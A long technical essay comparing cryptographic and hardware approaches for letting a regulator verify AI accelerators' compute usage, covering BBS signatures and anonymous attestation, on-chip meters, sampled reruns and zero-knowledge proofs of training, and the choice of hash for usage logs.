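Let the chip's private key be $x$ and its public key $W = xP_2$, where $P_2$ is a fixed point in the second group. To sign a time label $t$ and a counter reading $v$, the chip computes

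$$B = P_1 + tH_1 + vH_2, \qquad A = \frac{1}{x+e}\,B.$$

Here $P_1$, $H_1$ and $H_2$ are fixed public points in the first group, and the chip obtains $e$ by hashing its private key with the messages. (The specification adds a term to $B$ that ties the signature to its context.) The signature is the pair $(A, e)$, 80 bytes long whatever the number of messages. Someone who knows the messages can check it with

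$$h(A,\, W + eP_2) = h(B,\, P_2),$$

which holds because $(x+e)A = B$.

The chip performs one point multiplication in the second group when it creates its key. After that, it needs only hashing, division modulo the group's order and arithmetic in the first group, and it never computes a pairing. Coordinates in the first group have 381 bits, close to the 384 bits of the curve that NVIDIA's networking parts use. Signing hardware of the right width may therefore already exist, but it would have to accept a different prime.

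### Hiding the reading and keeping the signature's force

If the operator showed $(A, e)$ to the regulator, the regulator could test every possible reading against it. The operator therefore picks random numbers $r_1$ and $r_2$ and sends three new points:

$$D = r_2B, \qquad \bar A = r_1r_2A, \qquad \bar B = r_1D - e\bar A.$$

Substituting $B = (x+e)A$ gives $\bar B = x\bar A$. The regulator can check this relation with the pairing equation $h(\bar A, W) = h(\bar B, P_2)$, without seeing $A$, $e$ or $B$.

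Numbers modulo 17 can stand in for points to illustrate the arithmetic. Let $x = 3$, $e = 2$ and $B = 10$, so that $A = 10/5 = 2$. With $r_1 = 2$ and $r_2 = 3$, the operator gets $D = 13$, $\bar A = 12$ and $\bar B = 26 - 24 = 2$. This matches $x\bar A = 36 \equiv 2 \pmod{17}$.

The operator must also show that it built the three points from a signature on the right messages. It uses a Schnorr-type proof that it knows $e$, $r_1$, $r_3 = 1/r_2$ and $v$ satisfying

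$$\bar B = r_1D - e\bar A, \qquad P_1 + tH_1 = r_3D - vH_2.$$

Under the second equation, $r_3D$ is a correctly formed $B$ for the public time $t$ and a hidden reading $v$. The operator masks each unknown with a random number, derives a challenge $c$ by hashing, and answers for $v$ with $\hat v = \tilde v + cv$, where $\tilde v$ is the mask. It needs a pairing only if it first checks the chip's signature.

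*Blind BBS Signatures* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) adds the step that a range proof needs, called committed disclosure. The operator makes a fresh Pedersen commitment to $v$ and proves that it can open the commitment, using the same mask $\tilde v$ and challenge as in the signature proof. One answer $\hat v$ must then satisfy both the signature's equations and the commitment's, so the committed number is the signed number. The regulator adds up the commitments as before and asks for a range proof on the slack.

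Each reading takes 304 bytes for the signature proof and 80 for the commitment and its extra answer, or 384 in total. With one new reading per chip each month, the example fleet would send 3.8 megabytes. Lehmann and Zacharakis report in *Device Binding for Anonymous Credentials on Legacy Phones* that the BBS part of an identity proof takes a few milliseconds, so 10,000 of them would take about a minute.

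A chip could also sign its reset count and firmware version as further messages, and the operator could disclose those while hiding the counter. *BBS and Modular Sub-proofs with JSON Web Proofs* (Bormann, 2026) is a draft of a credential format that works this way. It includes a range proof for intervals up to $2^{64}$ wide and a proof that two commitments contain the same number. BBS software normally hashes each message before signing, and hashed counter readings can't be added or compared with a limit. The draft lets the signer mark a message as a plain number instead, but the security analysis of that option has not yet been written.

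As with in-circuit verification, the regulator sees nothing the chip produced, which closes the chip's covert channels. The operator's software could still leak data through the random numbers in the proof. Looker and colleagues recommend generating them all from a single random seed, which limits how many bits an intruder can manipulate.

### Ten thousand visible keys

BBS hides the signed data and the signature, but the regulator must know the signer's public key $W$ to do the pairing check. This hardly matters for identity cards, because one government key signs millions of them. A person is better hidden when more people could have given the same proof. Slamanig (2025) calls this group the anonymity set in *Privacy-Preserving Authentication*. Looker and colleagues therefore warn against signers using a different key for each small set of users.

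If each of 10,000 accelerators signs with its own key, each anonymity set contains one chip. The regulator can then count the fleet and follow each chip from month to month, as it could with on-chip commitments. Giving every chip the same private key would hide which chip signed a reading, but a thief who extracted the key from one chip could then sign readings for the whole fleet.

### Direct anonymous attestation

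Direct anonymous attestation (DAA) solves this by moving the BBS (or similar) key from the chip to the manufacturer. Each chip generates a secret number $f$, and the manufacturer signs it once to create a credential. With Kalos and Bernstein's extension, the manufacturer can sign a commitment to $f$ after the chip proves it knows the commitment's contents, so $f$ never leaves the chip.

To sign a message, the chip proves that it has a credential for some secret, and includes the message in the hash that produces the challenge. All these proofs verify under the manufacturer's single public key, so the regulator learns that a genuine chip signed but not which one. The chip can leave most of the work to its host computer, which randomises the credential. The chip then handles only the few steps that involve its secret $f$, again without computing a pairing.

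However, the message signed in DAA is public, so a chip that signed its plain reading would disclose it. The chip would have to sign a commitment to the reading instead, which again raises the question of who picks the blinding factor. DAA on its own hides which chip reported but not its reading, which BBS signing by each chip does hide.

Anonymity also creates an opening for fraud, since an idle chip could report twice and take the place of a busy one. The chip therefore attaches a tag

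$$T = f \cdot P_{\text{period}},$$

where $P_{\text{period}}$ is a point derived by hashing the name of the reporting period, and proves that the same $f$ is in its credential. Two reports from one chip in one period have the same tag, but tags from different periods look unrelated. IETF's *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (2026) specifies a pseudonym of this type for BBS credentials, computed from the holder's secret and a value that the holder and verifier share. Orrù, Tulloch and colleagues, in *SIGMA-RS*, show that the tag itself takes only one more linear equation in the proof.

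The regulator would use the tag to match each start reading to its end reading. The month-end changeover would work as it does for pseudonymous keys, with one signed commitment under each tag. Tags also limit the damage from a stolen secret $f$, which could otherwise sign for the whole fleet. With tags, a stolen $f$ yields only one accepted set of readings per period and can hide at most $M$.

The regulator would still count 10,000 tags. If the credential identified only the chip's manufacturer, the operator could also borrow an idle chip from another fleet, so the manufacturer or the registry would have to include the operator's name in the credential.

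### Use in TPMs and in Intel's EPID

Researchers developed direct anonymous attestation (DAA) for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in personal computers, because a fixed attestation key would have let websites and software companies track each machine. The TPM 2.0 standard includes an elliptic-curve version, which is good evidence that the chip's share of the work fits in a small, cheap component.

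Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) is a variant that also lets a verifier use one of a misbehaving chip's signatures to reject that chip. Intel built EPID into its processors and used it for Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a protected mode in which a processor proves to a remote party what code it is running. EPID's anonymity made a key leak harder to contain. When researchers extracted SGX attestation keys in the 2018 Foreshadow attack, they pointed out that nobody could trace a forged statement to the compromised machine.

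Intel later introduced an ECDSA-based alternative for data centres whose owners wanted to check attestations without contacting Intel, and it ended the EPID service for SGX in April 2025. EPID worked at scale, but its privacy was less valuable where one company owned all the machines. That privacy would be valuable again under a treaty that keeps the size of a state's fleet secret.

### Missing standards

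BBS has no approved standard yet. Looker and colleagues' draft belongs to the research arm of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and even if approved it would be an informational document, not a standard. The record for IETF's *The BBS Signature Scheme* (2026) showed the draft at revision 10, from January 2026, and not yet in final form. That revision was due to expire in July, and no later one seems to have appeared. ISO and the European standards body ETSI are also working on BBS, according to Lehmann and Zacharakis. The two extensions BBS would need here, committed disclosure and range proofs, are at an earlier stage.

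EdDSA has US government approval on only two curves, and Baby Jubjub isn't one of them. A manufacturer that sells to governments would be reluctant to certify a signing key on Baby Jubjub, although it could keep the approved ECDSA key for every other purpose. DAA has more support from standards, since both the TPM standard and ISO's 2013 standard for anonymous signatures include versions of it.

Slamanig notes that anonymous credentials still lack wide use after some 25 years of research. Circuit-based proofs, the alternative, aren't standardised either. Lehmann and Zacharakis report that more than eight years of efforts to standardise them have not produced agreement, and argue that a large circuit needs new certification whenever someone adds a feature. The lack of a standard is therefore a reason to delay, but a weak reason to prefer in-circuit ECDSA.

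### Silicon and side channels

In identity systems, the BBS signer is usually a government server, which its owner can update. The accelerator scheme puts the signer inside the chip, the hardest part to change. Firmware could in principle do the arithmetic, since signing once or twice a month doesn't require speed, but then the private key would pass through a general processor instead of staying in dedicated signing hardware. New silicon avoids that but takes years to reach data centres. If the usage counter needs new silicon anyway, the manufacturer could add the second key in the same generation of chips with little extra delay.

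Side channels, which leak clues to a secret through a computation's time, power use or radiation, are a more serious concern. Looker and colleagues require protection for the signer's private key during signing and for the hidden messages during proof generation, and they suggest code that takes the same time whatever the secret. An attacker targeting a government server behind locked doors has mostly timing to work with, but the operator of an accelerator has the chip on its premises, can measure its power use at leisure, and has a motive to extract the key.

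EdDSA adds a further risk, because it uses the same $k$ whenever it signs the same message. If an operator disturbs the chip's voltage during a second signing so that the challenge changes from $c$ to $c'$, the two answers reveal the private key:

$$d = \frac{z - z'}{c - c'}.$$

The chip could refuse to sign twice for the same nonce, or mix fresh randomness into $k$. Engineers have worked on such defences for ECDSA chips for many years, but BBS implementations have had far less scrutiny.

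### Joining BBS to chips that sign with ECDSA

Lehmann and Zacharakis's 2026 hybrid needs no new signing hardware. An issuer puts a phone's existing ECDSA public key into a BBS credential. When the owner presents the credential, the phone signs a random nonce with ECDSA, and the owner proves that the signature is valid under the hidden key in the credential.

Two features make this simpler than verifying an ECDSA credential. The nonce is public, so nothing has to be hashed inside the proof. The signature is also fresh each time, so the owner can reveal its point $R$. Dividing the ECDSA equation by $r/s$ leaves

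$$\frac{s}{r}\,R = \frac{e}{r}\,G + Q,$$

where $e$ is again the digest. Only $Q$ and the multiplier $s/r$ are secret.

Multiplying by a secret number takes many constraints, so Lehmann and Zacharakis remove it from the circuit. Write $u = s/r$. The prover commits to $uR$ and to $wR$ for a random $w$, receives a 128-bit challenge $c$, and reveals $cu + w$. The circuit then checks

$$(cu + w)R = c\,(uR) + wR,$$

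in which both multipliers are public. This roughly halves the number of curve operations. They implemented three versions for P-256.

| Method | Proof size | Time to make | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproofs, on a curve matched to P-256 | 1.46 KB | 344 ms | 54 ms |
| Plonk, a general proof system, emulating P-256 | 3.2 KB | 2.6 s | negligible |
| Schnorr-type proofs, no circuit | 172 KB | 356 ms | 680 ms |

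For accelerators, the manufacturer would issue each chip a BBS credential containing its existing ECDSA key. The hybrid would hide which chip had signed, but the signed message has to be public, so it would suit a chip that signs a commitment to its counter rather than the plain reading. The manufacturer could include a secret number in each credential, and the operator's software would use that number to compute the tag for the period.

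With two signed commitments per chip each month, the first method would take the example's operator just under two hours on one processor thread and the regulator 18 minutes. The proofs would total 29 megabytes. Proofs for chips that use P-384 would take several times longer and need their own matching curve. Bormann's draft reserves a place for such a proof with P-256 keys but does not yet specify a method.

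## The case for trusted devices, inspection or proof of the work itself

All the cryptographic designs rely on each chip to count its own operations, then use a proof so that the regulator need not trust anyone to add up the counts. Sceptics think this puts a lot of effort into the easy part, because a small device that both sides trust could do the addition. Checking that the counters are accurate and finding out what the chips were computing are harder, and a proof of the total does neither. Some sceptics would therefore inspect samples of the work, and others would prove the training computation itself.

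### Letting a trusted device do the addition

The guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose sits between an AI chip and everything outside its sealed enclosure, so it can monitor all the data and instructions that go in and out. When the chip produces an intermediate result, such as updates to a model's weights, the guarantee processor attaches a signed "receipt" recording how many FLOP went into it. Other guarantee processors check and combine these receipts. If three chips contributed to a result, the combined receipt can show either their total FLOP or only that the total is below a limit.

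In the worked example, the guarantee processors could send their signed readings to one of them, which would check 20,000 signatures, add up the usage and sign a statement that the total is at most $10^{13}$ units. This would need no proof circuit or blinding factors. An ordinary processor could do it in under a minute, and the regulator would have one signature to check.

Receipts can also track a model's total compute when a training run lasts two months or moves between two operators. The regulator could then apply a threshold like the EU's to the model itself, which a monthly fleet total doesn't allow.

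However, adding up receipts for a model can count the same work twice. Suppose two chips load weights that took 100 units to produce, do 10 units of work each and merge their results. Each receipt shows 110 units, for a total of 220, but the merged result took only 120. If this happened at every training step, the count would roughly double each time, and even a small run would soon appear to break the limit. The guarantee processors therefore have to record where each contribution came from and count shared history once. Petrie and colleagues leave the details to a companion report. They also mention an unsolved problem, which is that an operator could do computation elsewhere and bring in the results disguised as training data.

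The best argument for a trusted adder is that a regulator who believes the counter already trusts a device on the operator's premises. But the adder is a greater risk than any single chip because it signs the final total. Someone who stole its key could hide any amount, while someone who stole one chip's key can hide at most $M$. The regulator could reduce this risk by choosing the adder at random or having several devices repeat the sum.

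A guarantee processor is a general-purpose computer that accepts new firmware. In one configuration, it stops the AI chip from working unless the owner installs regular updates, perhaps every three months. Both sides would have to trust the factory, the enclosure and whoever signs the updates. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the keys and can permanently disable the chip. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source, but they expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections, which would require a registry of owners and locations.

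### Three designs for a meter

Ansari compares the guarantee processor with two other ways to meter an accelerator.

| Design | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks spread over the chip | Thousands of small circuits each hold an allowance that falls as the chip works | An attacker has to defeat many blocks | No single boundary protects them |
| Enclosed processor | A guarantee processor watches the chip from inside a sealed enclosure | Engineers can concentrate their defences on one boundary | Single point of failure, with an unknown effect on speed |
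| Adapted performance counters | New logic sets a maximum for counters the chip already has | Lowest cost | Software can reach the counters through firmware |

The first design resembles a prepaid electricity meter. Each block controls a piece of the chip's essential logic and shuts that piece down when the allowance runs out, unless the chip has received a new signed licence. A regulator that issued allowances totalling $L$ would know, without any report from the operator, that the fleet could not exceed $L$. In the worked example, an equal share would be $10^9$ units per chip, about 39 per cent of what a chip can do in a month. Busy chips would run out while idle ones had some left, so the operator would need a way to transfer allowances between chips. If the regulator had to approve each transfer, it would learn how the operator distributes its work.

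Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that 40,000 transistors per block will be too few once designers add protection against side channels and voltage attacks.

Ansari suggests using adapted counters first, for domestic regulation of cooperative companies, and enclosed processors later, for treaties. But all three designs are rated "requires R&D", because nobody has demonstrated a working prototype and nobody knows how well a meter would resist tampering by an owner with physical access. The H100's security features aren't much help, because NVIDIA built them to protect cloud customers from one another. According to a RAND report that Ansari cites, they don't protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack.

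### Tampering with the counter

The likely attack depends on the operator. According to Ansari, a company that wants to avoid reporting would mostly attack the software, for example by altering firmware that the chip fails to check properly. A well-funded group could disturb the chip's voltage to corrupt the counter. A state's laboratory could open a chip and rewire it with an ion beam, but only one chip at a time. The greater danger from a state is sabotage during design or manufacturing, which could affect every chip.

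The worked example shows why the number of chips matters. An operator whose fleet did $1.2 \times 10^{13}$ units of work could hide the excess by setting 1,667 counters to zero or by leaving that many chips off the registry. If it reset the counters, an inspector who examined 25 chips at random would have about a 99 per cent chance of picking at least one altered chip, but would detect the alteration only if it left visible traces.

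An operator could use malicious firmware to make every counter record 17 per cent less computation than the chips performed. An inspector could check for this by running a workload of known size and comparing the counter's reading with that size, much as officials test petrol pumps. But the firmware might detect the test and count correctly until it ended.

Ansari argues that tampering can remain possible as long as it costs a company more than compliance would and, when a state does it, leaves evidence that inspectors can find, as with the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safeguards. The sceptics can fairly say that a regulator would need inspectors anyway, because a falsified counter defeats a zero-knowledge proof as well as a trusted adder. But those inspectors would examine hardware, and the operator could still keep the counter's readings private.

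### Sampling the work and running it again

A regulator can check what the chips computed by asking for some of the work to be repeated. In an early method called proof-of-learning, the developer saves copies of a model's weights during training and records which data it used, so that a checker can rerun short segments. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit adapted this idea for regulators. In Ansari's account, firmware on the chip would save weights at intervals and hash them, and inspectors would collect the logs from a sample of chips. Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for checking the training record and instead suggested a neutral computing cluster that both sides trusted.

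Cankaya's design doesn't need a cluster that both sides trust. The regulator's network taps record signed hashes of the traffic, and the regulator later picks some to check. The operator brings the underlying data to a sealed room with three small groups of computers, one each from the operator, the regulator and a third party. Optical splitters send the same input to each group, and the result leaves the room only if all three agree. Both sides can inspect a splitter under a microscope, since the simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together.

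Rerunning a large model takes fast processors, which both sides may distrust. Each party therefore uses a small, simple computer to supervise a faster one. The small computer sends the faster one the inputs but not the operator's claimed result, so a compromised processor can't simply return that result.

Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If a fraction $p$ of the records are false and the regulator checks $n$ of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

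$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With 300 checks, the regulator has a 95 per cent chance of catching an operator who falsified 1 per cent of its records. It would need 3,000 checks to have the same chance of catching one who falsified 0.1 per cent. These numbers don't depend on fleet size. Cankaya assumes that a state would cheat only if it expected to go undetected, so even a modest chance of detection could deter it. But a hardware fault can also produce a mismatch, so the two sides would need an agreed way to investigate before accusing anyone.

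Rerunning a sample of the work gives the regulator much more information than a compute total. The regulator can identify the model and, with suitable software, look for signs of banned use. Cankaya's examples of possible treaty rules include a list of approved models and a list of banned uses, and a fleet could break both rules while staying well below $10^{25}$ FLOP.

Sampling tests only the declared jobs, so it could miss an undeclared one that pushes total computation over the limit. Cankaya would compare the declared work with the hardware's capacity and, optionally, test the machine's memory. In that test, the regulator fills the free memory with random data, then requests randomly chosen pieces of it, with a deadline too short for the machine to fetch them from elsewhere. If the machine answers in time, it has no room for a hidden job.

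The regulator would have to trust the guards, the cabling and the perimeter, since a hidden job could send out its results by radio or along a power line. Cankaya aims only to keep such channels below a few kilobits per second. The operator would have to trust the sealed room, because the regulator's computers handle model weights and customer data there, and even a leak of a few bits could matter. Most of the parts already exist, though, and would work with today's accelerators. But training is harder to monitor than answering queries, because the taps would have to surround the whole training cluster or handle the much faster links inside it.

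Zero-knowledge proofs, Cankaya's fallback, would make the sealed room unnecessary. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At that rate, 3,000 checks would occupy one GPU for 28 days, which an operator with 10,000 accelerators could easily spare. But frontier models are far larger, and zkLLM proves a version of the calculation with simplified arithmetic.

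### Proving the training run

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposed a way to prove the arithmetic that the GPUs actually perform. Computers round floating-point numbers after each operation, so the order of addition affects the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, but adding the two 4s together first gives 1,010. The operator would have to fix the order of every addition to be able to rerun any training step and get identical numbers.

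Before training, the operator commits to a private description of the procedure, the dataset and the initial weights. It uses Merkle trees for the dataset and the weights, hashing each item and then hashing the digests in pairs until a single digest, the root, remains. It can later prove that one number belongs to a table of a billion by supplying only about 30 other digests. The operator then proves one complete training step on data the regulator picks at random, which ties the description to a real computation.

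During training, the GPUs hash six tables of intermediate results in each layer of the model at every step, and the operator publishes the roots in a chain. The regulator signs the end of the chain before it reveals which steps it will check. For each of those steps, the operator reruns the work and proves in zero knowledge that a random sample of the numbers is correct. If the sample includes 4,605 entries from each large matrix multiplication, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1 per cent of a multiplication's entries is about one in $10^{20}$.

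All these commitments come from the operator, who could invent a consistent record of a computation that never happened. A network anchor prevents this by independently hashing the traffic between servers. The anchor can be a tap that belongs to the regulator or, in a weaker version, a network card in the operator's own servers with firmware signed by the manufacturer.

The proof can also carry a running total of FLOP:

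$$F_t = F_{t-1} + F_{\text{step}}, \qquad F_t \le F_{\max}.$$

Here $F_{\text{step}}$ follows from the private description, so the chip doesn't need a usage counter. If an operator secretly trained on twice as much data as declared, half the training steps would use data outside the commitment, and seven random checks would have a 99 per cent chance of exposing this. A larger model than declared would have weights that don't fit the declared dimensions, and extra training steps would show up as extra network traffic.

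Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give figures for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and assume a training budget of $100 million. Only the first figure in the table is based on measurements, and those come from a much smaller model.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the arithmetic repeatable | 1.6 to 8.2% of training | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s |
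| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5 to 1.5% of training | Estimated for optimised software |
| Storing recent weights | Under 0.1% of training | Estimated |
| Total overhead for the operator | About 2 to 10% of training | Estimated |
| Proving one full training step | About 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs | Estimated |
| All checks in a 100,000-step run | About 0.33% of the budget | Estimated |
| Time to a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Estimated |

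The measured overhead rose from 1.6 to 8.2 per cent as the training texts lengthened from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, so longer texts could push it higher. The tests also left out tensor parallelism, a common way to split each layer of a model among several GPUs. Making tensor parallelism repeatable with existing software would cut the bandwidth of the exchanges between those GPUs by at least 64 per cent, though Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom software to avoid most of that loss.

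Earlier estimates put the overhead of proving training at about 500,000 times the original computation. The new estimate is lower largely because the proof covers only a sample. Proving one full step would cost an estimated 14,000 dollars, so proving all 100,000 steps would cost 1.4 billion dollars, or fourteen times the training budget. Sampling would probably miss a single altered step, but it is good enough for a compute limit because an operator would have to add a lot of hidden work to gain much.

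The 36-month estimate depends on solving several open problems. Nobody has produced a proof of the backward pass of training, which calculates how to adjust the weights, for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this their highest-risk milestone and say failure would force them to redesign the protocol. The current design also excludes reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Much frontier development relies on these methods, so the design covers only part of the work a regulator would want to check.

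The regulator would have to trust the network anchor above all. The security analysis assumes that the operator hasn't compromised the tap. Neither version can monitor traffic between GPUs inside one server or detect a secret training run on chips outside the monitored network.

### The reply from supporters of counters

Supporters of counter proofs can answer that proving a sum of signed numbers takes far less computation than proving training. If each chip signs a hash of its reading, the example fleet's monthly proof takes about 500 million constraints. One training step in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design takes about $2.6 \times 10^{13}$, roughly 50,000 times as many, even though the training proof checks only a sample of the numbers. The comparison is rough because the two proofs could use different fields and proof systems, but no such difference would close a gap that large.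 With Pedersen commitments, the operator might need only one range proof.

A counter proof also works for any kind of model. The operator doesn't have to fix the order of additions, keep an 810-gigabyte copy of the weights from each recent step, or write a formal description of its training code. Reinforcement learning and answering users' queries add to the count like any other work. The total includes every registered chip's reading, so it has no sampling error. It also counts each operation once, on the chip that performed it, which avoids the double counting that receipts for a model must be designed to prevent.

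Privacy is the other main advantage. A counter reading contains nothing about a model's weights, data or design, so a flaw in the proof's privacy would expose usage figures but not the model. A proof of training reveals the number of steps and the model's approximate scale, while Cankaya's method puts the operator's most sensitive data in a room with the regulator's computers.

Supporters have a weaker answer on timing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that custom verification chips would take six to ten years to reach regulators, and Ansari cites an estimate for on-chip metering that totals five and a half to eight years. Network taps could start with the accelerators already in data centres. A counter proof could do so only if new firmware on those chips could keep a count the regulator would trust.

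## Which hash function the usage log should use

Two signed readings show how far a chip's counter moved during a month, but not what happened in between. The chip could record that history in a hash-chained log. At each hour $j$, it hashes the new reading $v_j$ together with the previous digest:

$$h_j = \mathrm{Hash}(h_{j-1},\, j,\, v_j).$$

At the end of the month, the chip signs only the last digest, and the operator keeps the readings. A proof about the log therefore has to recompute every hash, so the choice of hash function largely determines how much work the proof takes. The manufacturer has to make that choice years ahead because accelerators stay in service for a long time. Standard functions such as SHA-256 have resisted attack for decades but require many constraints in the proof. Proof-friendly functions require about a hundredth as many, but cryptographers are still working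 out how safe they are.

### What an hourly log adds

If the operator deleted or altered the entry for hour 300, every digest from that hour on would change, and the last one would no longer match the digest the chip signed. The proof circuit therefore starts from last month's signed digest, recomputes the 720 hashes and checks that the result matches this month's signed digest. It also checks that, from each entry to the next, the hour number rises by one and the reading rises by no more than $3.6 \times 10^6$ units, the most a chip in the worked example can do in an hour.

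A counter that reset in mid-month might still end above its starting value, so comparing only the first and last readings could miss the reset. The log would show a reset as a drop from one hour's reading to the next, and a power loss as a gap in the hour numbers. The regulator could count each doubtful hour at the hourly maximum, a much smaller penalty than counting the chip's whole month at $M$. The example's slack would cover about 555,000 doubtful hours.

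The chip writes the log, so firmware that miscounts would also write false entries. A signed count of resets would require far less hashing than the log and would still reveal a reset. But the log is more useful in a dispute, because it shows which hours are in doubt and lets the operator prove its usage for a different period without new signatures. If the chip also signed its end reading separately, the operator could limit proofs of the log to the months that the regulator challenged.

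If the regulator sees the signed digests, one entry a month must contain a blinding factor.

### SHA-2 over a prime field

A log entry consists of a 32-byte digest, an 8-byte hour number and an 8-byte reading. These 48 bytes fit in one block of SHA-256, so the example fleet's log takes 7.2 million single-block hashes a month.

SHA-256 mixes eight 32-bit words in 64 rounds, using rotations, additions modulo $2^{32}$ and the bitwise operations AND and "exclusive or" (XOR). In a prime-field circuit, where every bit is a separate variable, rotations take no work because they only relabel the bits. But the XOR of two bits is

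$$a \oplus b = a + b - 2ab,$$

which takes a multiplication. Each round has enough XORs and similar operations for about 220 multiplications. The circuit must also split each sum back into bits to discard the carry, which takes about 70 more constraints. The 64 rounds therefore take about 19,000 constraints, and expanding the block into 64 words takes another 8,000.

Published counts are close to this estimate. Frigo and shelat used a standard tool to generate a circuit with 29,725 constraints for one block and 60,053 for two. Nobody appears to have published a count for SHA-384. If SHA-384 takes about 2.5 times as much work per block, as estimated earlier, one block would need around 74,000 constraints.

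### One round of Poseidon

Poseidon, published in 2019, works directly on field elements. A common version has a state of three elements, and a full round changes it in three steps:

1. Add a fixed public constant to each element.
2. Raise each element to the fifth power. Cryptographers call this nonlinear step the S-box.
3. Multiply the state by a fixed matrix, so that every new element depends on all three old ones.

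A small example modulo 17, with cubes instead of fifth powers, shows the arithmetic. Adding the constants $(2, 5, 8)$ to the state $(3, 1, 4)$ gives $(5, 6, 12)$, and cubing gives $(6, 12, 11)$. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns this into $(35, 41, 40)$, which is $(1, 7, 6)$ modulo 17.

Only the S-boxes need constraints, since a circuit can add elements and multiply them by constants without using any. Each S-box raises an element to the fifth power, which takes three constraints, one each for $x^2$, $x^4$ and $x^5$. To save work, most rounds are partial rounds, which apply the S-box to a single element. For a 254-bit field, the three-element version has four full rounds, 57 partial rounds and four more full rounds. That makes $8 \times 3 + 57 = 81$ S-boxes, or 243 constraints. Each hash takes two field elements as input, enough for the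 previous digest and a number that contains both the hour and the reading.

| Hash function | Constraints per entry | Constraints for 7.2 million entries |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | 29,725 | 214 billion |
| SHA-384 (estimate) | about 74,000 | about 530 billion |
| Poseidon | 243 | 1.7 billion |

Checking that each hourly increase is within range adds about 170 million constraints, whichever hash the chip uses.

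Several other hash functions resemble Poseidon. Poseidon2, from 2023, keeps Poseidon's S-boxes but uses simpler matrices, so ordinary processors can compute it faster. Rescue-Prime alternates between fifth powers and fifth roots. Computing a root is slow, but checking one takes only three constraints, because the circuit can raise the claimed root to the fifth power. Reinforced Concrete splits field elements into small digits and replaces each digit using a table, which suits proof systems with lookups.

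Outside a proof, proof-friendly hashes are often orders of magnitude slower than standard hashes on conventional hardware, according to Sheybani, Gong and colleagues (2025), who built versions for reconfigurable chips to narrow the gap. The slowdown would barely affect an accelerator that hashes one reading an hour. Speed matters more in the training proof that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose. Their design uses Poseidon for the GPUs' intermediate results, because the proof has to open those hashes, and SHA-256 for the records of network traffic.

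### Attacks on reduced and full versions

These hashes are easy to prove because they need few multiplications, but *ALFOMs and the Moirai* (Boeuf and Perrin, 2025) explains that this also makes them more vulnerable to algebraic attacks. An attacker can write Poseidon's output as a polynomial in an unknown input and look for a root. Each round can multiply the polynomial's degree by five, so after 65 rounds the degree could reach about $10^{45}$, which is far too high for the attacker to find a root. Attackers therefore look for inputs that keep the degree low.

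The usual test is the constrained-input, constrained-output (CICO) problem. The attacker sets part of the input state to zero and has to find values for the rest that make part of the output zero. From late 2024, the Ethereum Foundation, which supports development of the Ethereum blockchain, paid bounties for solving this problem on versions of Poseidon with fewer rounds. *Poseidon Cryptanalysis Initiative 2024–2026* puts the programme's budget at over 1.5 million dollars. Its author, Khovratovich (2026), works at the Foundation and helped design Poseidon.

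For the version with three elements in a field of about 255 bits, researchers had solved the challenges with six full rounds and eight or nine partial rounds within weeks. Nobody had solved those with 11 or 16 partial rounds when the offer ended in December 2025. Bak, Bariant and colleagues (2026) won several of the prizes, including some for versions over 31-bit fields, and describe how in *Claiming bounties on small scale Poseidon and Poseidon2 instances*.

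The full version of Poseidon has 65 rounds, and the largest bounty challenge solved had 15. But bounties only test practical attacks, and theoretical attacks cover more rounds. Grassi, Koschatko and Rechberger (2025) also found inaccuracies in Poseidon's original security analysis, which may have misestimated how many rounds it needs.

Poseidon2 lost more of its security margin. In *Skipping Class* (February 2026), Merz and Rodríguez García used its simpler matrices to skip rounds. For one recommended set of parameters, they improved on the best algebraic collision attack by a factor of $2^{106}$, though the function still met its claimed security level. The Foundation then moved its bounties back to the original Poseidon, whose matrix mixes the state more thoroughly. Khovratovich's bound rules out skipping four rounds with such a matrix, but nobody has settled whether an attacker can skip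 three.

The Foundation also offered prizes for partial collisions in a full-round version with 16 elements of 31 bits each. In April 2026 someone won the lowest prize by finding two inputs whose outputs matched in three elements. Those elements total 93 bits, so a brute-force search would need about $2^{46}$ hashes, which is feasible without any weakness in Poseidon. Matching a fourth element this way would take over 40,000 times as many hashes.

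The newest results come closer to a full attack on 31-bit versions. In *How to Attack Poseidon via Smart Subspace Restriction*, Bhati, Tariq and Ashur (2026) solve CICO for up to 28 of 31 rounds, but only after cutting the initial full rounds from four to one. With two initial full rounds, they reach 20 rounds. With three, they mostly give estimates, such as about $2^{121}$ bit operations for the harder step on a 16-round version. All the attacks they list reduce the number of initial full rounds, so those rounds now provide much of the security margin. In *Top Gun*, Sanso and Vitto (2026) present a new way to control the degree but likewise describe the recommended versions as intact.

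Jo (2026), in *Midpoint Reset*, produced a collision in a version of the hash function with all 28 rounds. The attack uses a matrix constructed to suit the existing constants, so it doesn't apply to the standard matrix. But Jo's matrix passed the designers' checks, as did weak matrices that Vitto (2026), in *Slipway*, constructed by another method. A manufacturer or state that chose its own parameters could hide a weakness in this way. The regulator should therefore insist on published parameters and let nobody choose their own.

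Some attacks on the hash function would not help an operator falsify a log. The chip makes the entries, so the operator would need to find a false log that ends in a digest the chip has already signed. Finding any two inputs that share a digest is easier, but it helps only if the operator can make the chip log one of them, perhaps by supplying the blinding factor.

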